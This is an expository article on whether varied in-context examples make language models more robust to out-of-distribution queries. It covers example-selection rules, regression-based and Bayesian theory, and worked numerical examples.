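# Why varied in-context examples might make language models more robust to out-of-distribution queries

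## The question, and how variety in a prompt is measured

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to adapt to a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each worked example, an input together with its output, is a demonstration. The new input that the model must answer is the query, and the number of demonstrations, K, is the number of "shots". A two-shot prompt for judging the mood of reviews could look like this:

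> A thriller that runs out of ideas in half an hour. → negative
>
> Warm, funny and beautifully acted. → positive
>
> The kettle stopped heating after two days. →

The model continues the text, ideally with the word "negative". *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) writes the distribution of the answer $\hat{y}$ as $p_{LM}(\hat{y} \mid d_1, \dots, d_K, x)$, where $x$ is the query and each demonstration $d_i = (x_i, y_i)$ comes from a larger pool of labelled examples.

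Both demonstrations above are film reviews, while the query is a shopping review. The query is therefore out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the demonstrations. Prompt writers usually choose the examples that most resemble the query. In *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025) compared this practice with rules that also favour examples unlike each other. They worked with pools of 600 to 12,000 examples, mostly put four or eight in a prompt, and concluded that variety helps more when the query and the demonstrations come from different distributions. Whether that holds in general, by how much, and why depends a good deal on what "different", "varied" and "robust" mean in a given experiment.

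### What counts as a different distribution

The joint probability of an input $x$ and an output $y$ factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so a distribution shift can change which inputs occur, how outputs depend on inputs, or both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classified over 400 papers that test generalisation and found little agreement on which kind matters. Studies of prompting use "out-of-distribution" for at least four different situations.

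The film-to-shopping prompt is a change of domain, meaning that the subject or style of the text changes while the task stays the same. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case, with one set of questions about Wikipedia articles and another about Amazon product reviews. A domain has no precise definition, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, so the distance between two domains is partly a matter of judgement.

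A query can also combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, the pool might contain "Which rivers are in Texas?" and "What is the longest river?", while the query asks for the longest river in Texas. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, study this in semantic parsing, which translates a question into a formal program such as a database query. Their queries need program structures that are missing from the pool, and often no single example is similar enough to serve as a template for the answer.

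There are also shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the demonstrations but not in general. Hupkes and colleagues describe a well-known example in datasets for natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers tended to write contradictions with negation words, so a model could often answer correctly without comparing the sentences. A prompt can contain a similar shortcut by accident. If every negative review in it has the word "not" and no positive one does, the model may wrongly label the query "I could not stop laughing" as negative.

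Finally, the query may be harder than the examples. Xiao and colleagues mention someone who has elementary-school mathematics problems and wants to solve one from middle school. *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), a benchmark of planning problems, includes a test in which the prompt shows five trip plans, each with two fewer cities than the trip in the query. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tests whether a model prompted with easy problems can solve more difficult ones. Hupkes and colleagues do not list difficulty as a separate type among their six types of generalisation, though it is one of the more common reasons a prompt is inadequate.

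A remedy for one of these shifts may not help with another. Adding another film genre to the prompt, for example, does not teach a model to plan a longer trip. Whether a query counts as out-of-distribution also depends on the demonstrations. A large model was very probably trained on shopping reviews, even if the prompt contains none. Developers often keep their training data private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a query is new to the model or only new to the prompt.

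### Choosing the examples

Selection rules need a way to say how alike two inputs are. The usual method passes each text through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector $E(x)$, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{\langle E(x), E(x') \rangle}{\lVert E(x) \rVert \, \lVert E(x') \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Three of the four rules that Xiao and colleagues compare use this value.

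Random selection draws K examples from the pool without looking at the query. TopK takes the K examples with the highest similarity to the query. The other two rules add a diversity score, which rates a candidate $x$ against a set $S$ of examples already chosen:

$$\text{diversity}(x, S) = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \text{sim}(x, s)$$

In words, it is one minus the candidate's mean similarity to the chosen examples.

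Div first builds a varied subset of $m$ examples, which is the same for every query. It starts from one random example and repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest diversity score. It then applies TopK inside the subset. If $m = K$, the query has no influence, and if $m$ is very large, Div becomes TopK. Xiao and colleagues set $m$ to 100 in their main experiments.

TopK-Div builds a fresh set for each query $q$, one example at a time. At each step it adds the candidate with the highest value of

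$$\alpha \cdot \text{sim}(x, q) + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{diversity}(x, S)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of similarity against variety. Xiao and colleagues mostly use one half. For the first pick $S$ is empty and the diversity score counts as zero, so the choice goes by similarity alone. It follows that with one shot TopK and TopK-Div are the same rule. Xiao and colleagues describe Div as the case $\alpha = 0$, but this is only loosely true: at zero the formula ignores the query, whereas Div still ranks its subset by similarity to it.

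A small pool of examples with made-up similarities shows where the rules differ. A and B are near-duplicates, both close to the query. C is somewhat further from it, and D is about a different topic.

| Example | Similarity to query | Similarity to A | Similarity to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | – | 0.40 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | – |
| D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With two shots, TopK takes A and B. TopK-Div with $\alpha = 1/2$ also starts with A, then scores the rest:

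- B: 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.465
- C: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.65
- D: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.60

The second pick is C, because B adds almost nothing to A, and D, the most unusual candidate, has too little to do with the query. With $\alpha$ above about 0.75, the second pick would be B again, and with $\alpha$ below about 0.43, it would be D.

For the third shot, B's mean similarity to A and C is only 0.70, so it now scores 0.59 against D's 0.575, and TopK-Div selects A, B and C, the same three examples as TopK. Averaging lets a near-duplicate back in once the set contains something unlike it. A similar rule, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), avoids this. It has the same trade-off with $\alpha$ but subtracts the candidate's highest similarity to any chosen example instead of the mean. B's penalty is then based on its 0.95 similarity to A, so MMR picks D third.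 *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) uses MMR to reorder the examples nearest to the query. Two papers can therefore both report a "diversity-aware" rule but give the model different examples.

These scores also depend only on inputs. Ten film reviews that differ in every other respect will score as high as a balanced set even if all ten are labeled "negative". An embedding built to compare meaning may also represent two algebra problems about trains as near-duplicates when their solutions have little in common. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for mathematics and database queries.

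### What diversity leaves out

Diversity is how different the demonstrations in one prompt are from each other, by a stated measure. Coverage is how many of the parts or skills that the query needs appear somewhere in the demonstration set. The two often increase together, but not always. For example, "Which rivers are in Texas?" and "What is the longest river?" are similar, yet together they cover the question about the longest river in Texas. Three questions about populations, borders and mountain heights are more varied but cover very little of it. Random selection also tends to produce a mixed set, as Xiao and colleagues note, but it ignores what the query requires.

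Distance to the query is a separate quantity from variety among the examples. Two demonstrations can be near-copies of each other and both far from the query, or they can both be close to it and still differ from each other. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) therefore has separate terms for relevance to the query and diversity among the examples in its selection method. The two are hard to separate in experiments. In the two-shot example above, switching from TopK to TopK-Div made the set more varied but also lowered the average similarity to the query from 0.89 to 0.80. If accuracy rises after such a switch, the cause might be the added variety, or very close examples might have been hurting accuracy.

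Pretraining task diversity, the variety of tasks a model is trained on, is easy to confuse with variety in the prompt because the same papers discuss both. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Raventós and colleagues with models trained on linear functions. A model trained on a small set of functions answered as if every task came from its training set, while one trained on a large set could fit new functions from the examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) cites further work that ties varied training data to better out-of-distribution performance. Because this variety shapes the weights before anyone writes a prompt, these results are not evidence that four varied demonstrations work better than four similar ones.

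### Two meanings of robustness

Calling a rule "more robust" can mean that it is more accurate on shifted queries, or that its accuracy falls less under the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two hypothetical classifiers to show that these measures can rank classifiers differently. One drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and the other drops from 90% to 76%. The second loses 14 points and the first only 5, but the second is still more accurate on the shifted test.

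They report two numbers. Effective robustness is $\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$, where $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies of a model $f$ on the standard and shifted tests, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces. A useful intervention should raise both numbers, because an intervention can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both tests.

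Awadalla and colleagues applied the first of these measures to over 350 question-answering models. Models that used in-context learning kept more of their accuracy under shift than fine-tuned models, whose weights had received further training on the task. But the most accurate fine-tuned model roughly matched the best in-context model on the shifted datasets and beat it by more than 10 percentage points on the original dataset. In-context learning was therefore more robust by this measure, but accuracy alone was no reason to prefer it.

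Comparing selection rules raises the same difficulty. Xiao and colleagues sometimes argue from the size of the drop in accuracy, and random selection can look good by that standard. With Llama-3.1-8B and film-review queries, changing the demonstrations from film to Amazon reviews lowered accuracy by 3.1 points under random selection and 4.4 points under TopK, but random selection still finished lower, at 88.3% against 89.5%. An advantage of this design is that a harder test set cannot explain the drop, because the queries stay fixed and only the source of the demonstrations changes. But accuracy after the shift matters more to someone who needs correct answers, and a small drop means little without the starting accuracy.

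### Why variety might help

The literature offers four explanations, and more than one could apply to the same prompt.

The coverage explanation is that varied demonstrations together contain more of the parts or skills the query needs. *Legal2LogicICL* (2026), a paper on translating legal cases into logical formulas, gives a recent version of this explanation.

Another explanation is that varied demonstrations rule out tasks other than the intended one. A few similar examples may fit several tasks equally well, and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) distinguishes such "ambiguous" demonstrations from "identifying" ones.

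Variety might also reduce the copying effect, in which a model repeats the answer of the demonstration that most resembles the query. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this effect from combining information across the whole prompt.

The last explanation is that a varied set of demonstrations is more likely to contain at least one that helps. Demonstrations that are all alike tend to be useful or useless together, which Kapuriya and colleagues describe as "hit or miss".

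## Theory: what regression models say about varied examples

To prove that varied demonstrations help, theorists need a formula for how a model turns its prompt into an answer, and nobody has one for a large language model. They therefore study linear regression instead. Each input is a list of numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them. The weights define the task, and the model has to infer them from the demonstrations. Given a formula for how the model does this, theorists can calculate the error that results from a rule for selecting demonstrations. Variety usually helps under one common formula, but under another, the best demonstrations are those that resemble the prompts seen in training, which may or may not be the most varied.

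### The minimum-norm model

Xiao and colleagues represent each problem as a list $x$ of zeros and ones. Each entry is 1 if the problem has a particular feature, usually a skill needed to solve it, such as multiplying polynomials. The task is a list of weights $\theta$, and the correct output is $y = \langle \theta, x \rangle$, the sum of the weights of the features that are present.

Two demonstrations give two equations for what may be hundreds of weights, so infinitely many weight vectors fit them exactly. Xiao and colleagues assume that the language model predicts with the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest of these vectors. For a query $q$ the prediction is

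$$\hat{y} = q^\top X^{+} \mathbf{y}$$

where the rows of $X$ are the demonstrations, $\mathbf{y}$ lists their outputs, and $X^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which extends matrix inversion to matrices that are not square. The shortest solution is always a combination of the demonstrations, $\hat{\theta} = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_K x_K$, because any part at right angles to all of them would add length without improving the fit. It follows that a feature found in no demonstration gets weight zero, and that two features that always occur together get equal weights.

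Suppose the query needs skills 1, 2 and 3, each with weight 1, so that the correct answer is 3. Some examples in the pool also have feature 7 or 8, which have weight 0 and could stand for a topic or a turn of phrase. The first prompt contains {1, 2, 7} and {2, 3, 7}, each with output 2. Each demonstration has three features, and they have two in common, so the fit requires

$$3\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 = 2, \qquad 2\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2 = 2$$

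Both coefficients are 0.4. Skills 1 and 3 each get a weight of 0.4, while skill 2 and feature 7 each get 0.8 because they occur in both demonstrations. The prediction is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.6, with a squared error of 1.96.

If the second demonstration is instead {2, 3, 8}, the two demonstrations share only skill 2. The coefficients rise to 0.5, and the skills get weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The prediction is 2.0, with a squared error of 1.00.

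Both prompts contain all three skills, so coverage cannot explain the difference. In the first prompt, nothing distinguishes feature 7 from skill 2, so the minimum-norm rule credits them equally. Feature 7 receives 0.8 of each output of 2, and the prediction loses that amount because the query lacks the feature. In the second prompt, the irrelevant features receive only 0.5 of each output. Feature 7 is a mild shortcut, since it accompanies the answer in the demonstrations without contributing to it.

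A short formula covers every pair of this kind. If each demonstration has three features, two of which the query needs, and the pair has $s$ features in common, adding the two equations gives

$$\hat{y} = \frac{2\,(y_1 + y_2)}{3 + s}$$

The prediction depends on the demonstrations' outputs and on how many features they share, regardless of whether those features are skills or irrelevant details. The table below keeps {1, 2, 7} as the first demonstration and varies the second. The prediction and squared error use the weights above, with 0 for skills 4 and 5. The last column gives the expected squared error when every weight is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

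| Second demonstration | Features in common | Prediction (correct: 3) | Squared error | Expected error, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3, 7} | 2 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 0.207 |
| {1, 2, 8} | 2 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 0.207 |
| {2, 3, 8} | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| {3, 4, 8} | 0 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 0.111 |
| {4, 5, 8} | 0 | 1.33 | 2.78 | 0.389 |

The last two rows show the most varied pairs, but neither is the best. The pair with {4, 5, 8} is the worst because that demonstration is unrelated to the query. Even in a model where variety helps, the gain comes from examples that differ from each other but stay close to the query.

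### The two theorems

Xiao and colleagues prove two theorems about prompts with two demonstrations. Both theorems assume $4l$ features. The first $2l$ are skills, and every query has $l$ of them. The other $2l$ features occur only in demonstrations. The pool contains every possible demonstration of the stated kind, and the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, as in the last column of the table. The theorems compare expected squared errors. The query is out-of-distribution because each demonstration has only some of the query's skills, plus features that no query has.

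The first theorem, on coverage, assumes that each demonstration has $l/2$ skills and $l/2$ other features, where $l$ is an even number of at least 200. TopK-Div then has a lower expected error than TopK for any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Many demonstrations tie for the highest similarity because all of their skills are among the query's. TopK picks two of them at random, and on average the pair misses a quarter of the query's skills. TopK-Div picks a second demonstration that has nothing in common with the first, so the two cover all of the query's skills. Because this second demonstration also ties for the highest similarity, the value of $\alpha$ makes no difference.

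With $l = 200$, the correct answer averages 100. TopK-Div also predicts 100 on average, with an expected squared error of $l/24$, or about 8.3. A typical TopK pair shares about 50 skills and 25 other features, which lowers the average prediction to about 73 and raises the expected squared error above 700. The published proof puts the expected number of other shared features at $l/4$, although the setup implies $l/8$, and omits the uncovered skills from the error. The calculation here avoids both mistakes and reaches the same conclusion.

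The second theorem is meant to show a benefit "beyond coverage". Each demonstration now has $l - 1$ skills and one other feature, with $l$ at least 3, and TopK-Div has the lower expected error if $\alpha \geq 1 - 1/l$. In the worked example, $l = 3$, and TopK-Div first picks a demonstration such as {1, 2, 7} and then one such as {2, 3, 8}. This gives an expected error of 1/12, shown as 0.083 in the table.

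In this setting, TopK does not have to cover all of the query's skills, although Xiao and colleagues remark in the main text that both rules must. The examples {1, 2, 7} and {1, 2, 8} are each as similar to the query as any example in the pool, so TopK may choose both and miss skill 3. In their appendix proof, Xiao and colleagues treat this pair as a separate case and find the same expected error as for {1, 2, 7} and {2, 3, 7}, so the theorem still holds.

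The label "beyond coverage" fits less well. If the pool holds one copy of each example, TopK has 17 equally similar examples to choose from after {1, 2, 7}. Ten give the good kind of pair, two repeat feature 7, and five repeat both skills and so leave one uncovered. The last two kinds are equally bad, so five sevenths of TopK's disadvantage comes from missing skills. The worked example holds coverage fixed, so it is better evidence than the theorem for an effect beyond coverage.

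TopK-Div's advantage also shrinks quickly as problems become more complex. With random tie-breaking, TopK's expected error is 0.134 at $l = 3$ and 0.099 at $l = 10$, while TopK-Div's is 0.083 at both. The gap narrows because two randomly chosen neighbours rarely coincide in either respect at $l = 10$.

The condition on $\alpha$ requires at least two thirds of the weight to be on similarity when $l = 3$, and more for larger $l$, whereas the language-model experiments usually use one half. This is stricter than necessary. Replacing a skill that both demonstrations share with one that the query does not need lowers the weighted similarity by $\alpha/l$ and raises the weighted diversity by $(1-\alpha)/l$, so TopK-Div still chooses the nearest examples whenever $\alpha$ exceeds one half. At exactly one half, {2, 3, 8} and {3, 4, 8} tie.

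Both theorems concern averages over random tasks, so the less varied pair can still give a more accurate prediction on a particular task. Suppose skills 1 to 3 have weight 0.5 and features 7 and 8 have weight 1. All the demonstrations in the worked example still have output 2, so the predictions are still 1.6 and 2.0. But the correct answer is now 1.5, so the pair that repeats feature 7, which predicts 1.6, is much closer.

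Part of the average advantage also arises because the minimum-norm rule pulls every weight toward zero, while the true weights average one half. This pull affects more of the prediction when the demonstrations overlap. For $l = 3$, starting the predictor from the average weight instead of zero would reduce the expected error on the overlapping pairs from 0.207 to 0.117 and leave it at 0.083 on the good pair. Variety would still help, but by roughly a quarter as much.

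Neither theorem compares shifted queries with unshifted ones. Variety helps under the mismatch that Xiao and colleagues built into the setup, but the theorems don't show that it helps more with a mismatch than without one.

Their simulations cannot settle this either, because the queries and demonstrations come from the same distribution. They used 200 features, pools of 200 to 2,000 examples, and four or eight shots. More coverage usually went with less error, but not always. With eight skills per problem, four shots and a pool of 1,000, TopK covered 61% of the query's skills with an error of 9.55, while TopK-Div covered 75% with an error of 5.47. With eight shots and a pool of 2,000, TopK-Div still covered more, 94% against 81%, but had the higher error, 1.75 against 1.19. With three skills, both rules reached full coverage. In the pool of 1,000, TopK-Div then had slightly more error than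 TopK at four shots (0.18 against 0.15) and less at eight (0.23 against 0.43).

### When a transformer would use the minimum-norm rule

Xiao and colleagues support their assumption with an observation by Akyürek and colleagues that transformers trained on noiseless linear regression learned to predict with the minimum-norm solution when the prompt had fewer examples than each input had entries.

Theory also gives a reason to expect this. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) derive the predictor with the lowest average squared error on the training prompts. When the task weights are independent standard normal variables, this predictor is the minimum-norm solution if the outputs are noiseless and ridge regression if they are noisy. Ridge regression fits the demonstrations slightly less closely to keep the weights smaller.

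This result identifies the ideal predictor but does not prove that training finds it. It also applies only to prompts that could have come from the training distribution. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out that many predictors agree perfectly on the training data but differ on other prompts, so a model's predictions on those prompts depend on its architecture and training procedure.

They tested this with GPT-2-style transformers trained only on regression problems. The inputs had ten entries, each centred on zero during training. At test time they moved the centre of every entry to 2 or 4, in both the demonstrations and the query, without changing the relation between inputs and outputs. Accuracy declined gradually with the centre at 2, and at 4 the models no longer learned from their prompts. Given enough demonstrations, exact least squares would have solved the noiseless problems in both cases.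 The transformers had therefore learned a method that matches least squares only on prompts close to those seen in training.

### A formula derived from training

Another approach is to derive a formula from the training process instead of assuming one. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) does this for a single layer of linear attention. An attention layer compares the query with each demonstration and combines the outputs according to the comparison. Linear attention omits the softmax, which normally turns the comparison scores into positive proportions.

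The training prompts each contain $N$ examples and a new set of weights $\theta$. The inputs come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, a matrix that records how widely the inputs spread in each direction. At test time the layer receives $K$ demonstrations and a query, arranged as columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_K & q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_K & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

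The 0 marks the missing answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the lowest possible training error from suitable starting values. The trained layer scores each demonstration against the query, multiplies the score by that demonstration's output, and averages the results:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \, x_i^\top \Gamma^{-1} q, \qquad \Gamma = \left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\text{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I$$

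Here $\text{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $\Gamma$ is part of the trained weights and stays the same for every prompt. Since $y_i = x_i^\top \theta$, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y} = q^\top \Gamma^{-1} S \, \theta, \qquad S = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} x_i x_i^\top$$

where $S$ measures how the demonstrations in this prompt are spread. If the training prompts were long, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$. If the prompt also contains many demonstrations from the training distribution, $S$ is close to $\Lambda$ as well. The two matrices cancel, leaving $q^\top \theta$, the correct answer.

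This derivation doesn't depend on the query's distribution, so the trained layer tolerates a query shift, in which only that distribution changes. It does not tolerate a covariate shift, in which the demonstration inputs are spread differently than in training, because $S$ then no longer cancels $\Gamma$. For example, multiplying all the demonstration inputs by $c$ multiplies the prediction by $c^2$.

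For example, let the inputs have two entries, each with variance 1 in training, and let $\theta = (1, 1)$. The query (10, 1) is far from anything seen in training, and the correct answer is 11. With many demonstrations spread as in training, the layer predicts 11. If the demonstration inputs are twice as large, it predicts 44. If only their first entry is twice as large, it predicts 4 × 10 + 1 = 41. Least squares and the minimum-norm rule would both give 11 each time, because they calculate their correction from the demonstrations in the prompt. A wider spread therefore has different effects under the two formulas.

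Doubling the inputs does not change the angles between them, so the cosine-based diversity score from the previous section would not reflect the change from 11 to 44. Two sets can therefore score as equally varied under a selection rule and still have very different effects on the layer.

Too little spread also causes errors. Suppose every demonstration is an exact copy of the query, with the correct output. The minimum-norm rule then answers correctly, but linear attention multiplies the correct answer by $q^\top \Gamma^{-1} q$, which is typically about 20 if the inputs have 20 entries of variance 1 and the training prompts were long. Very similar demonstrations can therefore make this layer's prediction badly wrong, and more varied ones may bring $S$ closer to its training value. Once the spread exceeds that value, more variety makes the prediction worse again.

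The tolerance of shifted queries also depends on having many demonstrations. For long training prompts and inputs with $d$ entries of variance 1, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives an expected squared error of $d(d+1)/K$ on ordinary queries. With $d = 20$ and four demonstrations, the error is 105, while always answering zero would give 20. The layer needs more than 21 demonstrations to do better than always answering zero, so this kind of guarantee offers little support for a claim about four-shot or eight-shot prompts.

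Adding demonstrations to the test prompt does not remove every error either. If the training prompts had 100 examples each, $\Gamma$ in this case is 1.21 times the identity matrix, and the predictions converge to about 83% of the correct answer as the test prompt gets longer.

### What pretraining has to supply

Varying the spread of the inputs during training does not solve covariate shift for a single layer of linear attention. Zhang and colleagues prove that training still reaches the lowest error the layer can achieve, but the layer has only one fixed matrix to correct for many different spreads. When each direction's variance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average prediction is one third of the correct answer, even with unlimited prompt length. The matrix depends on the second and third powers of the variances, so the widest spreads dominate it.

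Larger transformers can adapt better. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 20-dimensional inputs. Models trained on inputs with one fixed spread handled moderate changes but failed when the variances were multiplied by 4 or 9. Training on varied spreads improved the results, though the models still did worse than least squares at the largest variances. Errors also jumped when test prompts were longer than any in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the position embeddings for the extra positions were never trained. Adding more demonstrations could therefore increase errors for a reason unrelated to their content.

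Training can vary the tasks as well as the inputs. The experiment by Raventós and colleagues, described in the previous section, varied the number of training tasks. Researchers have since studied how different from each other the tasks must be.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give a precise answer for linear attention. Their training tasks come from several groups, and the weight vectors of each group lie in their own low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane within a larger space. With sufficiently long training and test prompts, the optimal layer can solve any task that combines directions from these subspaces, even if the probability of meeting such a task in training was zero. The only remaining error is the noise in the outputs. For a test subspace tilted by an angle $\omega$ away from everything that the training tasks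 span, the expected squared error is

$$r \sin^2 \omega + \sigma^2$$

where $r$ is the number of dimensions that the training tasks span and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. At 30 degrees the layer misses a quarter of the variation in the correct answers, and at 90 degrees it misses all of it. The trained layer discards the directions that no training task used. Varied demonstrations cannot repair this, because the layer ignores what they reveal about those directions.

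These theorems cover only changes in the task, with the input distribution held fixed, so they do not apply to a query from a different source than the demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues also argue that groups of tasks with some shared structure speed up training, by up to about 17% in its slowest phase. Unlike the theorems, that estimate rests on a simplifying assumption about how training proceeds, which they check in simulations.

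*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) reports experiments with small GPT-2-style transformers. Each task is a weight vector with ten entries and length 1, so it is a point on a sphere. The training tasks lie within a chosen angle of one fixed direction, like a polar cap on a globe, and the test tasks can lie anywhere on the sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 models on caps from 15 to 180 degrees, where 180 degrees is the full sphere. Each test prompt contained 50 examples.

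Models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120 degrees, they did almost equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees. But in ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap already contains about 94% of the sphere, and a 135-degree cap more than 99%. So the models generalised to the tasks furthest from their training only after training had covered nearly all the others.

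A 15-degree cap contains vectors that span the whole space, so it should suffice by the criterion of Kwon and colleagues, but the transformers in the experiments by Goddard and colleagues failed outside such a cap. The results are compatible because Kwon and colleagues' theorems concern linear attention with very long prompts. A larger transformer can learn a predictor specialised to the narrow range of tasks it has seen, while linear attention is too simple to specialise as much. It is therefore risky to assume that the span condition is sufficient for real models, although Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern as their theorems in a GPT-2-type model trained on subspaces.

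Specialisation also has an advantage. With short prompts, the models that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks inside the cap, because training had already narrowed down the likely weights. Most few-shot prompts are short too. A model with a strong, correct prior about the task has less to learn from its demonstrations, so their variety should matter less. If the prior is wrong, even a few well-chosen demonstrations may not correct it.

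### From regression to language models

Xiao and colleagues prove their theorems from the minimum-norm rule. Zhang and colleagues prove what training does to one layer of linear attention. Applying either result to a language model requires further assumptions that nobody has proved.

One assumption behind the theorems is that the parts of a problem add up. In the worked example, a model that knows two of the three skills gets part of the answer right, but in a mathematics problem or a database query, one missing step usually makes the whole answer wrong. For such tasks, coverage would matter more than the theorems suggest, and a small reduction in misplaced credit might not change any answers.

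The theorems also assume that similarity counts skills exactly, which embeddings of real text do not. A selection rule that spreads its choices over topics may pick examples on many subjects that all need the same skill. Such a selection could still separate the skill from the topic, as features 7 and 8 do in the example, but it would not add coverage.

The theory is probably least realistic in how it treats missing features. The minimum-norm rule gives zero weight to a skill that appears in no demonstration, but most common skills appear in a language model's pretraining data, and the model can often use them without any demonstration. The theory therefore fits best when a task has conventions that the model does not know, such as an unfamiliar query language. Coverage should help less on a familiar task, such as judging the mood of a review.

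For linear attention, it is still unclear what in language corresponds to the covariance $\Lambda$. Pretraining text includes both lists of near-identical items and very mixed documents, so there may be no single spread that a prompt should match. Results from the GPT-2-type models suggest that larger networks partly correct for a changed spread, but those models were given only numbers.

The minimum-norm argument predicts that if two prompts cover the same skills and are equally similar to the query, the one whose demonstrations share fewer irrelevant features should give better answers on average. Experiments could test this, but switching from TopK to TopK-Div does not, because it changes coverage as well as similarity.

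## Theory: varied examples as evidence about which task is meant

The regression models in the previous section estimate numerical weights from the demonstrations. Another line of theory treats a prompt as evidence about which of many familiar tasks the user means. This makes precise the idea that varied demonstrations help by ruling out other tasks.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

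The words "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "physicist", "German" or "wise" (*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, 2026). Demonstrations show which kind of answer the user wants. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian" before asking about Marie Curie. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave the highest probability to "Polish".

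Their explanation starts from pretraining. Most documents keep to one subject and format, so a model can predict the next word better if it works out what kind of document it is reading. A prompt's demonstrations also have something in common, in this case "name, then nationality", and the model can infer it in the same way. For a task $t$, a query $q$ and demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, Bayes' rule gives

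$$p(t \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \pi(t)\; p(q \mid t) \prod_{i=1}^{K} p(x_i, y_i \mid t)$$

The prior $\pi(t)$ is how common task $t$ was in pretraining. Each of the other factors is a likelihood, the probability of that part of the prompt if $t$ is the task. The left side is the posterior, the probability of $t$ given the whole prompt. The model averages the answers under each task, weighted by the posterior.

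Nobody programs this calculation into a language model, but training pushes the model towards it, since no predictor has a lower average loss on the pretraining distribution than one that follows the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "amortized" inference because the model learns the procedure once and reuses it on every prompt.

However, a prompt jumps between demonstrations in ways that ordinary documents don't. After "German", a biography would normally give an occupation, not move on to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as demonstrations are added, as long as each demonstration provides more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between demonstrations obscure.

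### When variety changes the odds

Suppose two rules could explain the labels in a set of reviews. Under the mood rule, a label depends on whether the reviewer liked the product. Under the "not" rule, a review is negative if it contains the word "not" and positive otherwise. Both rules are equally likely beforehand, which rule is true doesn't affect which reviews appear, and labels follow the true rule 90% of the time.

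A positive label on a glowing review without the word "not" has a probability of 0.9 under both the mood rule and the "not" rule, so it leaves the odds between them at 1:1. Eight such examples also leave the odds at 1:1, even if they cover films, kettles, hotels and books. A positive label on "I could not put this book down" has a probability of 0.9 under the mood rule and 0.1 under the "not" rule, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the mood rule by nine.

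The last column below gives the probability that a Bayesian predictor labels the query "I could not stop laughing" as positive.

| Eight demonstrations | Odds, mood rule to "not" rule | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The rules agree on all eight | 1:1 | 50% |
| One separates the rules and favours mood | 9:1 | 82% |
| Two separate the rules and both favour mood | 81:1 | 89% |
| Two separate the rules and point opposite ways | 1:1 | 50% |

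Accuracy can't exceed 90%, because even the true rule is right only that often. Relying on a single separating example is also risky. If mood is the true rule, that example has a 10% chance of carrying the wrong label, which would make the odds 1:9.

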